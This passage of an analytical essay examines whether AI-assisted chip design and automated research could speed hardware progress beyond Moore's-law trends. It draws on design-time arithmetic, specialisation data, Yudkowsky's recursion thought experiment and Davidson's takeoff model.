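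The possible gain is also limited. Cutting design time from nine months to zero would improve chips by only another factor of 1.3. Eliminating the whole 24 months would make chips about twice as good on any given date, an improvement the industry already makes every two years. The example is also generous, since nine months is OpenAI's claim for Jalapeño and 24 months is the upper end of what its hardware chief called the usual time.

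Companies already avoid some of the delay by working on several generations at once. *How AI Chips Are Made* (Grunewald and Phenicie) puts the design time of a leading AI chip at a year or longer. Google put its second TPU into use 27 months after the first, but the third and fourth each came 15 months after the one before. The designs may have overlapped, so these intervals don't show how long each design took. A company with overlapping projects can release chips often even if each takes a long time to design, but every chip still reflects decisions made when its project began.

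### More attempts and more kinds of chip

The example assumes that technology improves at the same pace however quickly designers work. But some of that improvement comes from designers, who learn from the chips they finish. If they finish more chips per year, they may learn faster, and technology would then improve faster too.

Suppose process technology contributes 10 of the 35 percentage points (Dally's factor of three over twelve years is about 9% a year), and designers produce the other 25 by learning from each generation. They can't learn everything from a chip until they have a working one, and OpenAI waited about six months after Jalapeño's tape-out to get one. With six months added to both design times, a full cycle shortens from 30 months to 15. Designers would get twice as many attempts, which would double their contribution to 50 points and raise total growth to 60% a year. Hardware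 would double in about 14 months, and the faster growth would last as long as designers learned as much from each attempt as before.

Each design would probably teach less if designs came faster. Users would have less time to find a chip's weaknesses before the next design starts, and successive designs would have fewer new ideas and new kinds of model to respond to. Good architectural ideas may also become scarcer. Still, learning per attempt would have to fall by half to cancel out the increase in attempts, and designers can learn much of what they need from simulations without waiting for a factory. This potential for extra learning is the best reason to think that faster design could raise the growth rate without faster manufacturing progress.

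Cheaper design could also make specialised chips worthwhile for more tasks. *Arch2030* (2016), a report on the future of computer architecture, says that specialised hardware can be up to 10,000 times as energy-efficient per operation as software on a general-purpose chip. *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018) points out that such hardware is expensive because fewer applications share the cost. A company that spends $50 million a year on one computing task might halve that bill with its own chip, saving $75 million in three years. That could justify spending $20 million on the design, but not $100 million.

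The company still has to pay for masks and testing, which better design software doesn't make much cheaper, but it can choose a cheaper, older process. *Defying Moore* estimates that a 3-nanometre wafer costs 2.6 times as much as a 12-nanometre one. The article also models a specialised 12-nanometre chip that runs AI models 2.5 times as fast as Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100. The chip is only 1.4 times as fast as the 5-nanometre H100, and it is slower than the H100 in one of the training tests. Nobody has built the chip, so these comparisons set simulated speeds against measurements from real hardware.

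Some of the savings from custom chips come from avoiding Nvidia's profit margin rather than from better engineering. In Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e has about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, but the comparison uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU and what Nvidia charges its customers, which includes a large profit margin. If cheap design lets more companies make their own chips, they could pay less for computing even if the chips were no better than Nvidia's, though this too would be a one-time gain.

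### How far specialisation can go

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, tried to separate the benefits of specialisation from those of better transistors. They used data on more than 2,600 processors to estimate how much faster better transistors alone should make a chip, then divided the chip's actual improvement by that estimate to get what they call the chip specialisation return.

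Bitcoin mining is an extreme case, because the chips repeat one fixed calculation. Moving from ordinary processors to specialised chips improved performance enormously. After that, the specialised chips' performance per unit of area rose by a factor of 510, but better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, leaving a factor of only about 1.7 for everything else.

Graphics chips followed a similar pattern over a longer period. Between the 65- and 16-nanometre nodes, their frame rates in games rose 13- to 16-fold, while the specialisation return stayed between about 1.0 and 1.6. That return includes gains from better design tools, according to SIGARCH, an association of computer architects. The tools may still have been useful even though the return stayed flat, because, as Fuchs and Wentzlaff point out, keeping it constant is hard as chips become more complex.

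They found more room for improvement in neural networks, which were newer. On reprogrammable chips, the return improved by up to a factor of six within a few years, but they expected it to level off as the field matured. Dally's breakdown shows that specialisation for AI still had large gains to make, but several of the gains on his list are hard to repeat. For example, a chip that already does most of its arithmetic in large blocks has little instruction overhead left to remove.

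In 2024 Dally expected better number formats, sparsity and data movement to make chips another ten times as efficient. Nvidia's chips had become 1,250 times as efficient over the previous twelve years, and at that pace a tenfold gain would take about four years. Faster design could shorten that time, but the industry would then run out of these improvements sooner.

Specialisation can also waste space, because a chip with a separate unit for every task has units that are often idle. *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization* (2026) proposes making these units flexible enough to do several jobs each. Specialised hardware can also become obsolete when algorithms change. Faster design helps with this because companies can replace chips as algorithms change, which is easier than predicting what models will need two years ahead.

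### After tape-out

Even if AI finishes a design early, the chip still has to be made and tested. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, which typically takes about three months on a leading process. The factory or a contractor then cuts it into chips, tests them, packages the good ones and tests them again, partly at extreme temperatures and voltages. Engineers then get the finished chip working with its software. If they find a serious mistake, they may need new masks and another run, which can add months. *Defying Moore* puts the typical time from RTL to a working chip at about 18 months, and perhaps a third of that would remain even if design were instant.

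Buyers then need somewhere to put the chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Companies can build it while engineers design the chips, so construction doesn't always add two years. But a chip that arrives 15 months early is less useful if the building and its power supply are still finished on the old schedule.

Production capacity is another limit. High-bandwidth memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chips in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's guide, and nearly all of the chips come from TSMC. A better design gets more computing out of each wafer but doesn't increase the number of wafers available. New factories take years to bring into production. TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, using a process it already ran in Taiwan.

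A new kind of transistor takes even longer. *Intelligent Computing* (2022), a survey of the field, says a laboratory prototype typically takes around ten years to reach general manufacturing. Researchers at Berkeley demonstrated fin-shaped transistors in the late 1990s, and Intel first sold processors containing them in 2012. Many of the kinds of transistor that factories will use in the mid-2030s are therefore probably already in laboratories, however fast chip design becomes.

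### Computing inside the factory

To make transistors shrink sooner, AI would have to shorten the development of new nodes. If each node doubles density and the interval between nodes falls from three years to two, density growth rises from 23% to 35% a year. Speeding up chip design doesn't change this growth rate, but shortening the interval does, as the industry showed in the 1990s. Factories already use a lot of computing, but most of the measured gains are in the speed of particular tasks.

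Mask correction has improved most visibly. The software can work on many small regions of a mask at once, which suits GPUs. Nvidia sells a library called cuLitho that does this, and announced in March 2024 that TSMC was moving it into production. The two companies reported that, in their own joint tests, it ran about 45 times faster than ordinary processors for masks with curved shapes and nearly 60 times faster for conventional ones. Nvidia also reported a further twofold speedup from a generative AI model that produces a nearly correct mask for the usual software to refine.

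Nvidia had earlier said that a mask that took two weeks to calculate could be ready overnight. Even if this shortened the schedule by the full two weeks, hardware would be only about 1.4% better on any given date, at the 35% rate used earlier. The more important benefit may be that factories can run calculations that were previously impractical. Curved mask shapes can print more accurately than rectangular ones, so they may let engineers pack features closer together. The published speedups don't measure any such gain in density.

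Developing a manufacturing process involves more trial and error. Engineers adjust many settings at once, such as gas flow, pressure and temperature, and each test on real wafers takes time and money. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes etching machines, described a game in which people and algorithms had to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole. Each attempt had a notional price, and a simulator returned the result. Algorithms working alone usually did worse than the best engineer because they wasted attempts on hopeless settings. When the engineer made the early progress and an algorithm then made the fine adjustments, the cost fell by about half.

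Halving the cost of a step could help shorten a node's development, which includes hundreds of steps. But the game covered only one step, on simulated wafers, and a step that works alone can still cause problems in later steps. Better process simulators would help, but their accuracy depends on measurements from real wafers, which are hardest to get for materials and structures that nobody has made before.

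Inspection is a third use. Machines photograph wafers throughout production, and factories increasingly use image-recognition models to tell harmful defects from harmless marks, so engineers can find the causes of defects sooner. Chipmakers keep their yields (the share of chips that work) secret, so outsiders can't measure how much these models help. If a factory raised its yield from 60% to 80%, it would get a third more working chips from the same wafers. Going from 80% to a perfect yield would add only another quarter, but reaching a good yield sooner would let the factory sell chips from a new node earlier and free its engineers to work on the next one.

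## Does AI-driven design differ in kind or only in degree?

Engineers have used computers to design computers for fifty years, and chips have improved as fast as engineers could work with those tools. That trend is a sensible guide to future progress if AI is one more tool, but if AI replaces the engineers, the speed of research will depend on the chips themselves, which it never did during those fifty years.

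### The case for degree

Every major design tool since SPICE took over work that had needed skilled people. When logic synthesis began turning RTL into gates, engineers moved to the remaining work, mainly writing and checking more RTL. They became far more productive, but the industry used the gain to build bigger chips, and growth in transistor counts did not suddenly speed up.

On this view, language models are the next step in design automation. They write RTL, so engineers will spend their time on specifications and checking, and whatever is hardest to automate will limit the speed of design. The argument holds even if AI is very capable. Synthesis programs were already far faster than people at the task they automated, but that task was only one of many in chip design.

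AI research, where automation has gone further than in chip design, may show the same pattern. At the AI company Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). If writing code had been most of the work, one might expect research to have become several times faster.

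Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the loop in AI research is now strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or computing. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. They calculate that self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra point to make research 15% more productive. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said its Claude models made them about four times as productive. That works out to 9% for each of the 16 points Claude gained after February 2025, and the economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. So even a company that had automated most of its coding was probably still below the 15% threshold.

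This is useful but fragile support for the degree view. The 9% is an average over a period that began when AI did not clearly benefit engineers. The economists think the gain per point has been rising, so the latest value may be higher than the average. Two of them, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calculation "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They do not think the evidence rules out a long and rapid acceleration.

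History also supports the degree view only up to a point. Engineers could move to the remaining work because there was always some remaining.

### Engineers who run on chips

In 2008, Yudkowsky replied to Tyler in *Sustained Strong Recursion* by imagining that Intel's engineers, and everyone else on Earth, were software running on Intel's chips. They would therefore think faster whenever the chips got faster.

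Yudkowsky points out that the historical record fits two hypotheses equally well. Chips may improve exponentially with calendar time, or with the time researchers spend thinking and experimenting. Human brains run at a constant speed, so the two have always increased together. He prefers the second because research, not the passing of years, causes chips to improve.

Suppose, then, that chip speed doubles with every 18 months of the researchers' own time. The first doubling takes 18 months by the calendar. The researchers now think twice as fast, so they get through their next 18 months in nine of ours, and the 18 months after that in four and a half:

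18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months.

Infinitely many doublings fit into three years. Yudkowsky derives the same result with an equation. If *t* is calendar time, *s* is the speed of the chips and *y* is the time the researchers have experienced, then in our world s = e^t. For researchers who live on the chips, speed depends on *y* instead, and *y* itself passes at speed *s*:

dy/dt = s = e^y, so y = −ln(C − t),

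which becomes infinite at the date *C*. (The equation lets speed rise smoothly instead of in jumps, so the date comes sooner, after about 26 months.)

In his words, "Intel's engineers running on computers is not like Intel's engineers using computers." He had guessed that giving Intel's human engineers computers ten years ahead of their time would cut the doubling time from 18 months to 17. When he repeated this test of the loop's strength for researchers running on computers, he reasoned that chips six doublings ahead of their own would make their progress 64 times as fast by our calendar.

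Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". Researchers have to build things as well as think, so he had to assume that robots and sensors would speed up along with the chips. He also assumed that customers and investors would live at the same speed. Physics doesn't allow infinite computing, so the curve must eventually flatten. He also thought the example missed the most interesting question, because it makes minds faster without making them better, and a chimpanzee can't do a year of human work even in four years.

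Hanson objected in the comments that the model was extremely stark and left out things that even the simplest growth models include. Yudkowsky agreed that feeding progress back into itself does not always cause a runaway. If researchers reach a point where further work brings no improvement, running them on the chips they design won't help. He gave the example of a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. A compiler that optimizes itself gets faster once, but repeating the process brings no further gain.

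Part of the scenario has since become less far-fetched. Language-model agents run on chips, and Verkor's agents planned, wrote and laid out an accelerator in 80 hours. A faster chip speeds up the agent itself, which it never did for a human engineer. But the agents started from people's instructions, and nobody has manufactured their design as a purpose-built chip. Yudkowsky's calculation holds only if the entire cycle speeds up, including the factory.

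### What the forecasters assume about chips

The only data about chip research in Yudkowsky's model is the doubling time. Tom Davidson presented a more detailed model in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on how long AI might take to go from automating 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to automating all of them. Better chips matter in his model because they make it cheaper to train more capable AI.

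From historical data, Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computing per dollar. Bloom and colleagues' estimates give nearly the same ratio for Moore's law itself, since transistor density grew by 35% a year while research effort grew by 6.8%. The two ratios measure different things in the same industry, so they don't independently confirm each other, but they suggest that five to one is a reasonable figure.

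This ratio can fill one of the gaps in Yudkowsky's sum. His 18-month doublings come from an industry that kept adding researchers, and at five to one, each doubling needs about 15% more research than the last. If a fixed number of researchers run on the chips, they work twice as fast after the first doubling but have 15% more to do. The second doubling then takes 10.3 months, the third takes 5.9, and the whole series takes about 42 months instead of 36.

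The diminishing returns seen in the past would therefore hardly slow the runaway if researchers running on chips did all the work. The dispute is mostly about whether they would.

#### Partial automation

Davidson also models the case where AI does only part of the research. If it does a fraction *x* of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and research speeds up by at least

1/(1 − x).

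If AI workers also far outnumber the people they replaced, the gain can be larger, up to the cube of that number by his best guess. Automating half the tasks would therefore make research two to eight times as fast.

He adds that some of the work needs equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace by thinking. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no more equipment could make hardware research about 100 times as fast. This limit matters a great deal for chips because so much of the research takes place in factories. A limit of ten times would mean a very different future, and his summary offers only weakly relevant evidence for choosing between the two figures.

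In Davidson's best-guess scenario, automation shortens the transition from about twelve years to five, counting its effects on software and the wider economy as well as on chips. Without automation, spending more on hardware research would work slowly. Davidson expects the annual budget to grow by 17% a year once investors take AI's potential seriously, but growth in cumulative spending would take about eight years to exceed 10%. Computing per dollar would at first double only about every three years.

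#### More chips instead of better ones

Forethought distinguishes between better chips and more chips, which explains how AI could grow quickly without changing the pace of Moore's law. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's figure for growth in performance per dollar is about 1.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, better performance per dollar therefore accounts for about a third of the growth in capacity, and buying more chips accounts for the rest. More chips can run more AI designers even if no chip is better than the last. But this feedback loop depends on money, factories and electricity, and faster chip design does little to provide them.

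*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines technological and financial feedback loops in one model. Research in one sector helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of research elsewhere makes growth infinite within six years. No real economy would do that, but the result somewhat supports Tyler's complaint that an experiment on Intel alone leaves out most of the loop. Software could supply most of the acceleration, with chip research contributing a little.

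#### A threshold for chip research

Cunningham and colleagues leave estimating the loop's strength in chip research for future work. They cite Bloom and colleagues for the general point that in semiconductors, existing technology does not by itself make discovery fast enough to sustain acceleration. But their method can be applied to the figures already used for Moore's law.

One estimate of the return to research is the growth rate of a technology divided by the growth rate of the effort spent on it. For AI algorithms this is about 1, because the technology and the effort both roughly triple every year. For chips it is about 3.6, because the technology grew by 35% while research input grew by 9.6%. (The 9.6% assumes a compute share of 0.1.) The same percentage increase in research effort has therefore produced much more improvement in chips than in AI algorithms, so AI would not have to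 help chip research as much to start an acceleration.

With a compute share of 0.1, diminishing returns in chip research come to 0.275. Cheaper design computing already offsets 0.1 of that. To offset the other 0.175, the better AI made possible by a 1% improvement in chips would have to raise research input by 0.175%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 1% more training compute adds 0.065 points to the capabilities index. Each point would then have to make chip research about 3% more productive, compared with 15% in AI research. The figure for chip research changes little with the assumed compute share, since a share of zero also gives 3% and a share of 0.3 gives 2%.

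A threshold of 3% per point compounds to more than 50% over the 16 points that Claude gained. The gain also has to apply to all the research behind Moore's law, including the development of new manufacturing processes. OpenAI's president said that AI shortened the Jalapeño schedule by weeks, and the design took at least nine months. That suggests a gain of perhaps 10%, and only in design. Chip research is probably still well below its threshold, though nobody has measured how much AI helps it overall.

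Crossing the threshold would not make the acceleration fast. Chan and colleagues point out that an AI company can use improved software in its research almost immediately, whereas hardware improvements usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

### Three tests

Some of the argument is only about words. As the METR note explains, some people call any feedback from AI to better AI "recursive self-improvement", while others reserve the term for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves without human help. If any feedback counts, Tyler was plainly right in 2008, and that tells us nothing about the future. It is more useful to ask three questions about the work itself:

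1. Does extra computing noticeably speed up the research?
2. Do the tasks left to people shrink towards none?
3. Do better chips make the designer more capable as well as faster?

The table applies them to an older tool, Google's placement agent and OpenAI's chip.

| Test | Logic synthesis | AlphaChip | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing speeds up research | A little | Very little | Somewhat, in parts of the design |
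| People's tasks shrink towards none | No | No | No |
| Better chips make a more capable designer | Hardly | Only at placement | Yes, but indirectly |

#### Extra computing

A faster computer shortens each pass of a synthesis program, so engineers can try more versions of a circuit before a deadline. But they spend much of their time deciding what to try. The share of Intel's research budget that went to design computing roughly halved between 2010 and 2024, which suggests that a lack of computing was not the main constraint on its engineers.

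On one test design, AlphaChip used thousands of times as much computing as a commercial placer and still produced a layout with longer wires. More computing would have helped it finish sooner, but placement is a small part of a chip project.

Jalapeño comes closer to passing. OpenAI's models searched for ways to improve its circuits. More computing would presumably have let them search further, but it would not have shortened the wait of about six months between tape-out and the first working chips. Verkor's accelerator is a clearer example, because a shortage of simulation servers limited how thoroughly the team could test it.

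#### What is left for people

Logic synthesis eliminated one job while others, such as checking designs, grew. AlphaChip took over macro placement and left almost everything else to people.

OpenAI used AI in more stages of the work on Jalapeño, but says that AI replaced none of the engineers. People had much less to do on Redwood and Frostbite. But nobody has manufactured either design as a standalone chip, so it is too early to say how much more human work it would take to turn them into products.

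The share of work left to people can shrink quickly once it starts shrinking. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own measurements, which show that AI did 1% of the company's research and development with only broad human supervision in March 2026 and 26% by August. But AI research is mostly digital, whereas chip research also needs factories and test wafers. Chip design itself is closer to AI research than to manufacturing, so it could follow a similar path while the rest of chip research lags.

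#### A more capable designer

A faster computer lets a synthesis program apply the same rules in less time. The program may find a slightly better circuit, but the extra speed will never give it new abilities, such as writing the specification. Programs gained new abilities only when people wrote better versions.

AlphaChip can learn, and Google says that the program's advantage over human engineers grew with each generation of TPU. Better chips could let it train on more examples. But it learns only macro placement, and even in that task, more computing would only help it optimise a score that can be better for a worse layout.

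Language models helped design Jalapeño, and these models become better at many tasks when companies train them with more computing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling the training compute adds about 4.5 points to the capabilities index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7. A company with better chips can therefore train a model that writes better RTL and may also take over checking, planning or other jobs that its predecessor could not do. No earlier design tool gained new abilities this way; faster computers did not enable SPICE, a circuit simulator, to design logic.

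Jalapeño is a chip for running trained models, so it contributes less directly. It can make AI designers cheaper to run and let them spend longer on a problem, but larger training runs depend mostly on other chips. A model that scores higher on a general index is not necessarily better at designing chips, especially when the designs are confidential and were not in its training data.

On these tests, logic synthesis and AlphaChip belong with the older tools. Jalapeño does too, judging by its effect on the schedule and the work people still did, but it differs in the kind of designer that helped make it.

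### How degree becomes kind

Chan and colleagues accept that better chips have long powered better design tools. They suggest automated AI research may differ in how much the AI contributes to its successor. As AI replaces people in more tasks, each improvement speeds up a larger share of the work on the next one.

Davidson's minimum formula shows why the share of tasks automated matters so much. Automating the first half of the tasks doubles the speed of research, and so does going from 98% to 99%. If the first half takes forty years, it adds less than two percentage points to annual growth, which would be hard to notice on a chart of transistor counts. At the same pace, going from 98% to 99% would double the speed of research in less than a year. Engineers who had only lived through the first half would have good reason to say that automation never changes the trend.

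A nuclear chain reaction follows the same arithmetic. If each split causes 0.5 more splits on average, one initial split leads to two in total. With 0.9 the total is ten, and with 0.99 it is a hundred. These are differences of degree, since any reaction below 1 dies out unless something outside keeps starting it. Above 1, the reaction grows by itself, so the material as a whole behaves differently even though each atom splits in the same way as before.

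Chip research has relied on a growing workforce from outside the feedback loop. Better chips led to more engineers only through the money that chip companies earned. AI that can do the engineers' work changes this, because each improvement in chips or software then enlarges the workforce. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation of AI research, even today's rate of efficiency gains would make the automated workforce 100 times larger within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

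How much of research AI must automate before it makes a difference in kind depends on how easily it can make up for a shortage of people. If every task is essential, the change comes only when AI automates the last human task, but it comes sooner if AI can work around the shortage.

Both sides can therefore be right about different periods. Tyler and Naam describe the decades in which people did most of the work, and the evidence for those decades supports them. Yudkowsky describes what could happen once people do almost none of it. It would be a mistake for him to treat a tool like AlphaChip as the start of that period, or for them to treat the past fifty years as proof that it can't come.

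The new period might also be short. If every generation of chips takes at least six months to manufacture and test, Yudkowsky's doublings would take 18 months, then nine, then six each after that. Growth would be exponential again, three times as fast as before, until chips approached a physical limit.

Progress toward the threshold could be much faster than the history of design tools suggests. In simulations with varied assumptions, the Open Philanthropy model gives a median of 4.3 years for AI to go from being able to automate 20% of the tasks in software and hardware research to being able to automate all of them. The transition takes less than 1.6 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 14.6 years in another tenth.
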